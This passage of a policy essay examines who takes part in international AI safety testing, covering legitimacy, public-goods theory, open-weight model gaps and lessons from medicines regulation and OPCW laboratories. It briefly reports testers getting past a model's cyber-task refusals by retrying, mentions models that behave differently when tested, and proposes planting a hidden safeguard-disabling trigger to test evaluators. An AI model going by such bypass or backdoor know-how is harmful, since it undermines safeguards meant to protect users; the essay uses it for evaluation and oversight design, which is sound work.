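The count is now more than two years old, though *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* still used it in November 2026. The count excluded UN initiatives, so the new UN bodies would not change it. Only about 30 UN members stayed away from the first Global Dialogue, so most countries now take part in some international talks on AI, but few belong to the group that develops and runs joint tests.

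### The paradox of participation

A country can have a seat in an institution and still have little influence. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) calls this the "paradox of participation", a term from earlier research. The institution formally includes people from the Global South, perhaps even in proportion to their numbers, but resources and the power to set priorities and make decisions remain distributed as before.

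Png compares this with what the Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui calls *gatopardismo*, which means advocating revolutionary change while altering existing power structures only on the surface. She wants countries in the Global South to challenge exclusive institutions, contribute their knowledge of local risks and develop alternative forms of governance, rather than stay away.

Kenya's role in the Network only partly fits the paradox. Kenya did not set the scoring rules, but its fraud tasks changed what the agent exercise tested, so its membership was not purely symbolic.

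Token seats can do harm by making an unequal body look fairer than it is. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021) discusses "participation-washing", in which a project gains moral legitimacy merely because somebody took part in it. Such a project gains legitimacy only in the sociological sense, in that outsiders trust it more although the participants have no more power than before.

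Counting seats does not show whether members have meaningful influence. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* argues that institutions count the stakeholders they consult but have no structured way to judge whether the consultation was meaningful. The Network could provide better evidence by publishing what each member proposed and what happened to each proposal. If Kenya had asked for a stricter definition of fraud and the lead institutes had refused, outsiders could judge whether the institutes had a good reason.

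Even if a government gains real influence, the people most at risk may not benefit. Png cites research that found little evidence that participation improves the material conditions of the most vulnerable in the long term. A Malawian official with a vote on scoring would still have to make sure that clinics acted on the results.

### Replies to these arguments

#### Being right

People judge a laboratory's measurements of lead in drinking water by whether they are accurate, not by whether the laboratory represents the world's population. The same applies to AISI's cyberattack tests, because a vote by 193 governments would not make their findings any more accurate.

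Wider participation could even make the results worse. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The IPCC's assessments also take six to seven years, and if testing AI models took that long, hardly anyone would still be using them when the results came out.

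This reply is strong where a test measures what a model can do, but weaker where testers have to decide what a model should do, such as how much it may say about mobile-money fraud before it fails the test. Technical skill alone cannot settle that decision. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) criticises accounts of AI governance that treat safety audits and benchmarks as clear signs that a system is acceptable, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis.

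Outsiders also need a way to know that a body is right. If nobody had checked an automated judge's accuracy in a country's language, that country's government would have good reason to doubt the judge's score, even if it turned out to be correct.

#### Binding nobody

The Network cannot compel Malawi to follow its guidance. Any group of governments may exchange information and publish advice without inviting everyone else, just as a university may publish research without asking foreign governments.

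The Network's methods would become harder to ignore if regulators, large buyers or standards bodies began to require them. At the United Nations Foundation's meeting, participants described technical standards as a "hidden power" in AI governance. The Network's first best-practice guide is only a few months old, so it is too early to know how much others will rely on it. Until they do, the Network's non-binding status is a good defence of its small membership. If its guidance became a condition of selling or buying AI, the countries that had to comply would have a much stronger claim to help write it.

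#### States and people

Treating states equally gives each person in a small state more weight than each person in a large one. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The countries in the Network have about one in seven of the world's people. Adding India would more than double the number of people the Network covers, while adding Malawi would increase it by about 2%.

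If the aim is to represent as many people as possible, India should take priority over Malawi because it has more people, but a small country in whose language AI systems have not been tested might do more to reveal risks that current members miss. Counting the absent states does not settle which aim matters more.

#### Governments and the people at risk

A government may not represent the people whom an AI system could harm. For example, a health ministry that has already bought a chatbot might prefer not to publish evidence that it gives dangerous advice. Png points out that Indigenous peoples' claims to control data about their communities can conflict with the claims of their own states. She also notes that rich countries have marginalised groups too, and giving their governments a seat may not help them.

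CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue* reports that the African digital-rights organisation told a Global Dialogue meeting in March 2026 that governments, large technology companies and richer regions should not shape AI governance alone. The organisation also said that civil society in the Global South needed both a role in setting priorities and the money to take part. In the chatbot's case, Malawian nurses and patients' groups could help decide what counts as a dangerous answer, whether or not Malawi joined the Network.

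Malawi's government may represent its patients badly, which weakens the case for simply adding governments to AI safety regimes. This does not justify the present arrangement, though, because the British government does not represent those patients at all.

### How governments have voted

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Secretary-General António Guterres, who had recommended the members, said the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing" regardless of their technological capacity, Newsday reported. The result shows wide support, although 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

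The United States had asked for the recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the US representative cited sovereignty and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Paraguay also voted against, but the UN's account gives no reason for its vote or for Tunisia's abstention. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links to Russian state institutions.

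Several of the United States' partners in the Network took the opposite view. The EU welcomed the panel in a statement that Australia, Canada and South Korea joined. The UK said the panel's legitimacy would depend on its independence, scientific rigour, integrity and ability to reflect diverse perspectives. It also urged the experts to publish their working procedures.

A body that represents more countries is not necessarily more acceptable to all of them. The US government helped found the Network but rejected the much more representative panel. This rejection matters for safety because many leading AI developers are American.

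#### What developing countries have asked for

Uruguay spoke in February for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN. It called for international frameworks that guarantee the "fair inclusion" of developing countries in shaping AI governance, and regretted that a vote was held at all. China asked the panel to make capacity building a core issue. Iran said developing countries' voices must be heard, and Mexico praised the panel's geographic and technical balance.

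Oweke reports that, in the negotiations that created the panel, the bloc had also proposed a loose link through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, and a greater role for governments in nominating experts. Global North countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides could appeal to legitimacy, since the developing countries wanted more input from governments and the Global North wanted to protect the panel's scientific credibility.

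The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, has published a more detailed list of priorities. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, Danish (2026) asks the panel to study AI's economic and social effects, access to AI and its benefits, and the fragmentation of AI governance. He argues that the many overlapping forums have often marginalised developing countries' priorities. He wants the panel to identify where governments discuss AI safety and assess whether the Global South is adequately represented there.

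His three priorities are access to frontier models, digital skills, and a fairer share of the money that companies make from developing countries' data. Joint testing of the models is not one of them. The Network could give every developing country a seat and still leave most of these demands unmet.

#### The vote in November

Developing countries do not always vote together. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Cuba called for developing countries to have a meaningful role in setting the rules for AI. Paraguay voted against the draft, while Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

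Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the resources that developing and least developed countries would need to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue. This is an example of Png's paradox. Zambia has the same right as the United States to attend the meeting in New York, but that right is of little use if Zambia cannot afford to send people who know the subject.

Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The EU complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. Because the opponents' reasons had little to do with excluding poorer countries, the vote is a poor measure of how many governments want developing countries to have more influence.

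### Thin evidence on acceptance

These votes and statements about UN bodies show that many governments want a larger role in AI governance, but they don't show that any government has rejected a test result because it had no part in the test. Diplomats also have reasons to complain about exclusion even when their ministries are happy to use the results, since a complaint may win funding or a seat.

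Much of the writing on the subject predicts that limited participation will make AI safety regimes less accepted, but doesn't measure whether it does. One example is the warning that China might feel excluded from the summits. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) raises the plausible possibility that sidelining the Global South would cause discontent in rich countries too, partly because many of their citizens have family ties to the excluded countries.

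Some writers favour wider participation mainly for reasons other than legitimacy. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) mentions equity and the need to understand how technology affects different communities, but suggests that the strongest argument may be that a regime must be global to be effective.

Researchers could test whether participation affects acceptance by showing health officials in several countries the same report on a chatbot and varying only who had designed and run the test: a British institute alone, a British institute with local reviewers, or a joint team in which local evaluators had set the scoring rules. They would then ask whether the officials would approve the chatbot or demand another test. If the answers hardly differed, exclusion would matter less for acceptance than many diplomats suggest. If officials trusted the report as soon as it mentioned local reviewers,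 whatever power those reviewers had, that would be evidence that token participation can win trust.

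## Does limited participation make AI safety regimes less effective?

A regime can exclude most governments and still protect their citizens. Malawi had no part in AISI's cyberattack tests, but if those tests lead a developer to strengthen its model's safeguards, Malawians are safer too.

Whether a small group of states is enough depends on the task. One capable institute can measure whether a frontier model can break into a network. But no group can recall a dangerous open-weight model once people have copied it, and a small group will miss many incidents outside its members' borders. Wider participation would help with such problems, though it would also slow decisions and make secrets harder to keep.

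### The case for a small group

Few countries build the most capable models. If the danger comes mainly from a handful of companies, the governments that can regulate them could remove much of it by agreeing among themselves.

*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post by Adan for the research organisation GovAI, lists this among the reasons rich countries prefer small forums. Small groups also agree faster, and other countries may adopt their rules later. For example, more than 130 countries joined a plan for a global minimum tax that began in the G20 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

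Agreements are also easier to enforce in a small group. The economist Scott Barrett explains why in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If two countries agree to clean up a lake they share, each can credibly threaten to pollute again if the other cheats, because neither wants to pay for cleaning up alone. If fifty countries share the lake and one cheats, the other 49 would mostly hurt themselves by polluting again, so the cheater has little to fear.

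Hazardous material, such as instructions for getting a model to perform at its best in a cyberattack, is also safer to share within a small group, because there are fewer places it could leak from.

These are good reasons to have a small group, but they don't justify the Network's current membership. The Network excludes China, whose companies publish many of the best open-weight models. A group chosen only for its power over developers would have to start with the United States and China.

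### Three kinds of public good

Countries can share a public good without using it up, and nobody can exclude those that have not paid for it. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of such a good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If each country i contributes xᵢ, the amount X available to all of them is:

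- **Summation:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions work this way.
- **Weakest link:** X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). A disease is eradicated only when the last country has got rid of it.
- **Best shot:** X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one successful attempt to deflect it would save everyone.

Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* explains that climate change is the hardest of these three problems because each country gains from the others' emissions cuts whether or not it makes any itself.

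*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same types to AI, treating breakthroughs in safety techniques as best-shot goods, basic monitoring in every jurisdiction as a weakest-link good, and shared assessment standards as the product of combined effort. The table extends the idea to more specific tasks.

| Task | Type | Whose contribution matters most |
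|---|---|---|
| Measuring whether a frontier model can attack networks | Best shot | The country with the best testers and model access |
| Inventing a better test for hidden behaviour | Best shot | Whoever succeeds |
| Stopping the release of dangerous model weights | Weakest link | Every country with a developer that could release them |
| Keeping hazardous test material secret | Weakest link | Every country that holds a copy |
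| Reporting AI incidents | Summation | Every country where people use AI |
| Testing safeguards in many languages | Summation | Countries whose languages nobody has tested |

A test result is a public good only if the tester publishes it or the developer acts on it. A result that AISI shared only with allies would be a club good, which members can share freely but outsiders cannot get.

#### Tests that one country can run for everyone

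Barrett argues that a country will probably supply a best-shot good, one that depends on the single best effort, if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Britain has enough to lose from cyberattacks to justify AISI's tests even if no other government helps pay for them. Kenya would add little by building a similar test network, although a second institute's results would help catch mistakes.

If no single country benefits enough to pay the whole cost, several have to share it, and each may wait for the others. Hirshleifer shows that this problem is worse for best-shot goods than for summation goods, and milder for weakest-link goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed the pattern in experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

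A small group may also neglect risks that mainly affect outsiders. Researchers in the United States developed polio vaccines for Americans that work just as well elsewhere, but rich countries had far less reason to develop vaccines for tropical diseases. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only a tenth of research funding went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. Similarly, one good safeguard test in Chichewa could serve everyone who speaks the language, but no government with a well-funded institute has much reason to pay for it.

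A safety method helps only if developers use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint international project on AI safety research. It argues that the project would eventually need a broad membership so that developers around the world would recognise and apply its results.

#### Permissive jurisdictions

A government that lets a company release a dangerous open-weight model could undo the work of all other governments. Smallpox eradication was similarly vulnerable. The last natural outbreak was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to contain it, every other country would have had to keep vaccinating.

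Suppose ten countries each have a developer that could release such a model, and each government has a 95% chance of stopping it. The chance that all ten governments succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If one government's chance is only 50%, the overall chance falls to 32%. Raising the other nine to 100% would increase the overall chance to 50%, but raising the weakest to 95% would increase it to 60%, so the regime would gain more from helping the weakest government than from any improvement by the other nine.

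Rich countries have paid for such help before. By Barrett's figures, ending smallpox was worth about $150 million a year to the United States alone, while all international assistance to the campaign came to $98 million. But every government wanted smallpox gone, and some may see open-weight models as good for their economies and not want to stop them.

Malawi has no developer that could release a frontier model, so its absence does not weaken this particular chain.

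#### Incident reports

Each report of an AI system causing harm adds to what everyone knows, although repeated reports of the same fault add less. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note that existing incident databases rely on news articles. They suggest that governments agree on a definition of an AI incident so that they can combine their records. Without those records, the databases would miss incidents that no journalist covers.

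Sometimes a single missing report matters a great deal. China kept the SARS outbreak secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. The international rules of the time required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had not broken them. Similarly, if criminals in Tanzania began using AI agents for a new kind of mobile-money fraud, the members of a reporting system that did not include Tanzania might learn of it only after it had reached other countries.

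### What additional testers add

Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw in a model. Five testers working independently have about an 83% chance that at least one of them finds it (1 − 0.7⁵). If all five use the same test set, they will mostly find or miss the same things, and the chance stays near 30%.

| Testers | Chance that at least one finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| One | 30% |
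| Five with the same test set | About 30% |
| Five with the same test set and one with different tests | About 51% |
| Five with independent tests | 83% |
| Six with independent tests | 88% |

A newcomer with different tests raises a group's chance of finding the flaw by 21 percentage points if the group shares one test set, but by only five points if the group's tests are already independent. Even a newcomer with a 10% chance of finding the flaw raises the first group's chance from 30% to 37%. A new institute that only repeats the benchmarks supplied with Inspect or Moonshot may train its staff well without finding anything new.

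Repeating a test can still be useful. In the Network's pilot, the US and Singaporean institutes got different scores on the same maths problems and so discovered that their setups differed.

Real testers are rarely fully independent, because they learn from the same papers and some flaws are hard for all of them to find. Suppose no tester can find half of the flaws, and each has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw in the other half. Each still finds 30% of all flaws on average, but five together find only about half, and a sixth with the same blind spots would add almost nothing. A tester who understood M-Pesa might find flaws that all the others had missed.

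The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If each of five testers independently had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a flaw, there would be a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, which somebody would have to investigate. Nor does the calculation account for the need to persuade the developer to fix a real flaw once a tester finds it.

### How fast capabilities spread

A small group of governments can control a technology only while its companies are the main source of it. Open-weight models shorten that time.

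In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar result for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on a cyber index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

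The gap seems smaller for general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind them.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far than the other two. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a cyber task, but the testers got round refusals by retrying a few times.

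A government cannot tell from the gap in release dates how long it has before an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes this gap from the time attackers need to get an adequate substitute and the time they take to carry out an attack. Defenders can use open-weight models too. When commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack, the AI company Hugging Face analysed it with GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

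AISI describes the gap between the release of the best closed models and of comparable downloadable ones as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare. Most governments and companies in lower-resource states have no such access, so the first comparable model they can use may be one that attackers can download on the same day.

#### Running a model and building one

Open-weight models give many more countries access to advanced capabilities, but this access is not evidence that many more countries can build frontier models. Governments in the few countries with leading developers can still decide whether to allow a release, while police, banks and network operators everywhere have to deal with the consequences.

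The consequences of releasing a model's weights are permanent. Websites such as GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that determined people can still find copies elsewhere. It also identifies Chinese companies as particularly important providers of open-weight models. An agreement between the Network's ten members would not bind those companies.

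The United States has not banned open-weight models at home either. According to Mozilla, the government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

#### Chips and overseas data centres

Computing chips are easier to control than model weights because they are physical goods and few companies can make the best ones. To preserve its lead in AI, the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. Chinese companies could still rent these chips in other countries' data centres. But a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

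The rule shows how much one powerful state can do without a broad agreement, although it is easier to enforce if the countries hosting the data centres help identify who is using the chips. It cannot affect weights that people have already downloaded.

### GovAI's arguments for early inclusion

Shortly before the first AI safety summit in November 2023, Adan accepted that small forums had advantages but gave four reasons to include countries in the Global South from the start.

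#### Later buy-in

AI safety regimes will need more countries to join as AI spreads, and governments that helped write the rules are more likely to follow them. Excluding countries early can also lock in rules that they will not accept. Adan cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement as examples, both of which failed after leading economies negotiated them without most other countries.

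Opposition within rich countries was enough to defeat both agreements, which weakens these examples as evidence. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012. The global minimum tax, which Adan also mentions, shows that countries sometimes join later anyway.

Open-weight models strengthen her argument, because if attackers can download a close match to a leading model within a year of its release, governments have little time to bring in new partners once they need them. Chip controls weaken the argument, since the United States could extend them to foreign data centres without first giving the host countries a say.

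#### Competing coalitions

Adan warned that countries left out of Western forums might turn to China, which had announced an AI study group within the BRICS group of emerging economies. These countries now have a practical reason to do so, because Chinese companies offer some of the best downloadable models. The US rule on data centres may give the countries that host them another reason.

A rival group makes AI less safe only if it has lower standards or doesn't share warnings. Two groups that designed their tests separately might find more flaws than one. Admitting Malawi to the Network would do little to prevent a split while China remained outside.

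#### Added expertise

This is the best-supported of Adan's arguments. Kenya's M-Pesa tasks exposed failures that the standard benchmarks didn't test for, and native speakers caught errors made by automated judges. Open-weight models make this local expertise easier to use, because an institute in Nairobi can test them without asking the developer. Chip controls make little difference to this testing, since small tests need few chips.

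The benefit depends on what a new member knows. A country with local experts on mobile-money fraud could add more to a fraud test than a country with a larger institute that uses the same benchmarks as everyone else. The Network could choose partners for particular tests based on their expertise, without deciding whether they should become full members.

#### Avoided injustice

Adan's final argument is that affected countries deserve a say. This argument is stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them from a country that objects. It may also apply to chip controls, for countries whose data centres lose customers as a result.

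An AI safety regime could be unfair and still prevent accidents. Unfairness makes it less effective only if excluded governments respond by withholding information or refusing to enforce its rules. Their complaints at the UN are not evidence that they have done either.

### Are there AI safe havens?

If only some countries regulate AI strictly, developers might move to one that does not. The papers discussed here predict such safe havens but do not document any. Blomquist and colleagues call the move "regulatory flight" and recommend broad participation in safety standards to prevent it, but they do not name a developer that has moved. Adan's example, a country that fails to stop the publication of AI tools for designing biological weapons, is also hypothetical.

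In the closest real case, Chinese companies went to foreign data centres to use chips they could not import. This shows that companies will move some of their work to get round a restriction, but not that they would do so to avoid a safety test.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that developers will not move to countries with weak rules, because few countries have had strict rules for frontier models for long. But moving would be costly, because a frontier developer needs huge data centres, reliable electricity and specialist staff, and most countries with weak rules lack at least one of these. It would also want to sell in large markets, whose governments can require tests before a sale wherever the developer is based.

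Small models are a greater concern. Adan points out that biological design tools need relatively little computing power, so people in many countries may already be able to build harmful ones. Chip controls would do little to stop them, and foreign governments cannot block a developer's sales if it gives its model away.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar danger, that production of ozone-destroying chemicals could move elsewhere if only rich countries banned them. Barrett explains that the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside and, from 1990, compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying. An AI agreement could offer similar compensation, but trade restrictions would be much harder to apply to an AI model that anyone can download.

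### The costs of inclusion

#### Slower agreement

Every new member takes up existing members' time. The more established institutes had only about 20 to 30 staff each in 2024, according to CSIS, so a few extra meetings could take people away from testing. Consensus also becomes harder to reach. If each member had an independent 5% chance of blocking a draft, the draft would pass about 60% of the time with ten members and about 8% of the time with fifty.

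CSIS suggests that new members first show a minimum level of expertise and capacity. The Network could work with other interested countries through partnerships with larger organisations such as the G20. Members could also specialise, and those that contributed more could have a greater say.

If the Network counted only money and engineers as contributions, it would keep out many of the countries whose tests would differ most from its own. It could avoid this by also counting test tasks, language reviewers and incident reports. Members could also go ahead with a project without waiting for everyone, as they did when they tested agents without the United States in 2025.

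#### Leaks of hazardous test material

Bucknall and colleagues warn that sharing evaluation methods could reveal how to get the best performance out of a model, or help a rival measure its progress towards a dangerous model. A joint exercise might also give a partner access to systems that it could sabotage.

They were writing about rivals such as the United States and China. Malawi is not Britain's rival, but thieves could still target Malawi's institute if it held the same files as Britain's with weaker security.

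Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as whether models give false or biased answers. They also point to early work on secure environments where evaluators can run a test without revealing the test data. They think governments can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems than on evaluations. For example, a Kenyan team could check a model's refusals in Kiswahili without seeing AISI's cyberattack tests.

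#### Diluted agendas

New members may want to discuss access to AI and its economic benefits, while existing members want to test models. Wider membership can also dilute responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a shared global task could take pressure off the companies and states with the most power over it. They propose building on national and regional arrangements, with clear responsibilities at each level. Climate negotiators faced a similar problem and adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but rich countries have more.

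CSIS recommends that the Network write down its research agenda and focus on a few specific projects. That would make it easier to turn down proposals unrelated to testing and send them to the UN Global Dialogue.

But new members would have little reason to cooperate if the agenda ignored their concerns. As Adan notes, they may see rules against the spread of AI as a threat to their development. If the Network wanted Malawi to report AI incidents, it might have to help test the health ministry's chatbot in return. That would take some of its members' time, but it would still be AI testing.

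## Must every country test for itself, or can it rely on others' results?

Most medicines authorities use other authorities' findings rather than repeat the trials behind every drug they approve, and spend their own time on what only they can check. Similarly, the 193 members of the treaty that bans chemical weapons depend on laboratories in 24 countries to analyse inspectors' samples.

Governments could divide part of AI testing in the same way. A few institutes would measure dangerous capabilities for everyone, and each country would check the systems it uses in its own languages.

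### Reliance and mutual recognition

Sillo (2024), presenting guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO), describes reliance as one regulator giving "significant weight" to another's assessments. The relying regulator still makes its own decision, so it can accept that a drug works but refuse to approve it, for example because the drug needs refrigeration that rural clinics lack.

Recognition goes further, because the authority accepts the other's decision as well as its evidence. It is mutual if each side agrees to accept the other's decisions. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) treats recognition as one form of reliance, along with others such as dividing the work of a review.

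Mutual recognition suits authorities of similar strength. A state that runs no tests has nothing to offer in exchange, but it can still rely on other states' results. Governments also have little to recognise from AI safety institutes, which mostly publish findings and do not approve models. Malawi, for example, could use findings from the UK's AISI today, but there is no British approval for it to accept.

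### How medicines authorities share the work

WHO runs two procedures for sharing assessments of medicines. One uses WHO's own assessment of a product, and the other uses an assessment by a strong regulator, such as the European Union's. Suppose a company wants to sell a malaria drug in a country whose authority takes part:

1. The company applies to the national authority and agrees that WHO or the stronger regulator may share its reports.
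2. The authority receives the assessment and the factory inspection reports in confidence.
3. It checks that the company is offering the same product, made in the same way, and that the conclusions hold locally. A drug that keeps for two years in Europe may not last as long in a hot storeroom.
4. It makes its own decision, normally within 90 days.
5. After approval, it watches for side effects, fakes and changes to the product.

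The second step depends on the company. According to WHO (2018), manufacturers decide whether to make the sharing of a stronger regulator's information possible.

WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends that national authorities concentrate on work that nobody else can do for them, such as monitoring products for harm, conducting market surveillance, and overseeing local manufacturing and distribution.

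Evidence on speed is limited. For diagnostic tests, WHO reports that 41 national authorities had joined a similar procedure by late 2025, and that 38 products had got through it in an average of 71 days. The authorities therefore tend to meet the 90-day target, but the average does not show how much time the procedure saves. To find out, WHO would have to compare these products with similar ones that took the ordinary route in the same countries. The figures also exclude medicines, and 38 products is few for 41 authorities.

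### How the chemical weapons regime shares laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the treaty and investigates alleged attacks. When its inspectors need a sample analysed off-site, the treaty requires at least two OPCW-designated laboratories to analyse it, so a mistake by one need not determine the result.

Any laboratory in a member state can seek designation, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. It must first be accredited for the quality of its work and then do well in the OPCW's proficiency tests. For each test, an experienced laboratory adds chemicals to samples. Participants must identify the chemicals and supply enough data to prove each finding.

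A laboratory gets an A for identifying every chemical, a B for missing one, a C for missing more but still finding over half, and a D for finding fewer than half. If it reports a chemical that is not there, it gets an F, however well it did otherwise. This strict penalty makes sense because a false finding could lead the world to accuse a country of a chemical attack.

To qualify, a laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests. It normally has to take a test every year to stay on the list, and the OPCW can suspend or remove it after a bad result.

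#### Where the laboratories are

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries. Fourteen are in Europe (including Russia), ten in Asia, two in the United States, one each in Türkiye, Australia and Brazil, and none in Africa.

National wealth only partly explains this pattern. India has two designated laboratories and Pakistan has one, while many richer countries have none. Many of the laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries, which can pay for specialist work that has few commercial customers.

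Wealth does not guarantee good results either. Four of the 29 laboratories were under suspension in March 2026. The four with a C or worse in their recent tests were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

#### Help for African laboratories

Algeria's National Institute of Criminalistics and Criminology asked the OPCW for help in 2014. OPCW experts assessed the institute and drew up a plan, and the institute's scientists trained at a designated laboratory in Finland. In 2023 the institute began working with a German military laboratory, with EU funding. The OPCW designated the institute in April 2024, and the OPCW's Director-General said there were now designated laboratories on every continent (OPCW, 2024).

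The achievement did not last. The table shows how African laboratories performed in the three tests whose results the OPCW published in March 2025, August 2025 and March 2026.

| Laboratory | March 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | B | F | Did not take part |
| Nigeria | D | C | B |
| South Africa | C | Withdrew | B |
| Morocco (gendarmerie) | Did not take part | C | C |
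| Morocco (police) | Did not take part | Did not take part | Trial: 7 of 7 chemicals |
| Kenya | Did not take part | Did not take part | Trial: 3 of 7 chemicals |
| Tanzania | Did not take part | Did not take part | Trial: 0 of 7 chemicals |

Algeria's laboratory got an F for reporting a chemical that was not in the sample. In March 2026, less than two years after its designation, the laboratory was no longer on the OPCW's list. The failed test is probably why, although the list does not give a reason.

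Nigeria's results are more encouraging. In early 2025 its laboratory and Kenya's took part in a British-funded project that included courses in Finland and the Netherlands, according to the OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Within a year, Nigeria went from proving one of eight chemicals to proving six of seven. Some of that gain may reflect an easier test, since only two of the 17 regular participants got an A in August 2025, compared with 12 of 25 in March 2026. Two more A's in a row would give Nigeria the ratings it needs.

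The OPCW also pairs laboratories. South Africa's laboratory works with one in the Netherlands, and the Moroccan police laboratory, which found all seven chemicals in its unscored trial, works with Lawrence Livermore in the United States. Broken equipment can undo this help, so the OPCW has begun a course for African laboratories on maintaining their instruments.

The experienced laboratories take turns running the tests. In the test that ended in March 2025, Britain's laboratory at Porton Down prepared the samples and a Brazilian army laboratory marked everyone's results, including Germany's and Russia's. In the Network's exercises, by contrast, the lead institutes have done most of the scoring themselves.

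### Which AI test results travel

A result travels if the relying state will use the same model in much the same conditions as the tester did.

| Question | Does a foreign result travel? | What the relying state should check |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help someone attack a network or make a pathogen? | Mostly | Which version the institute tested, and how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities |
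| Does the model behave differently when it detects a test? | Mostly | Whether the tester had access to the model's internals |
| Does it refuse harmful requests in English? | Partly | Whether the requests included local crimes |
| Does it refuse them in Chichewa? | Only if the tester used Chichewa | Who judged the answers |
| Does the clinics' chatbot give safe advice? | Mostly not | The whole system, with local patients and treatment guidelines |

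Countries can rely more on each other's evidence that a model has a capability than on evidence that it lacks one. If AISI shows that a model broke into a well-secured network, nobody needs to repeat the test to know that the danger exists. But if the model failed, a tester with better tools or more time might have got it to succeed. A state that relies on others' tests should therefore treat "we found no dangerous capability" as reflecting the testers' effort as well as the model's abilities.

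Systems adapted for local use are the hardest case. A supplier may train an open-weight model further on medical texts, connect it to Malawi's treatment guidelines and tell it to answer briefly. Each change can alter what patients read, and further training can weaken the safeguards that a foreign institute tested.

Richer countries could use some results from poorer ones. If Kenyan testers get a model to write a convincing mobile-money scam in Kiswahili, the developer, AISI and every government in East Africa can use the finding. People in Zambia and Mozambique also speak Chichewa, often called Nyanja, so a careful Chichewa test in Malawi could save its neighbours some work. They would still have to check for differences in dialect and medical practice.

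Proficiency tests like the OPCW's could identify testers that others can rely on. An experienced institute could plant flaws in an open-weight model, such as a hidden phrase that switches off its safeguards, and send it to other institutes to see who finds them. To test language skills, it could send them 200 Kiswahili answers that native speakers have already judged and compare their judgments. Kenya might pass the language test years before one on cyberattacks, and others could rely on it for Kiswahili straight away. The test's designers would need to decide how to penalise different errors, because in AI safety a missed danger may be worse than a false alarm.

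### Where the comparison breaks down

#### Models change after testing

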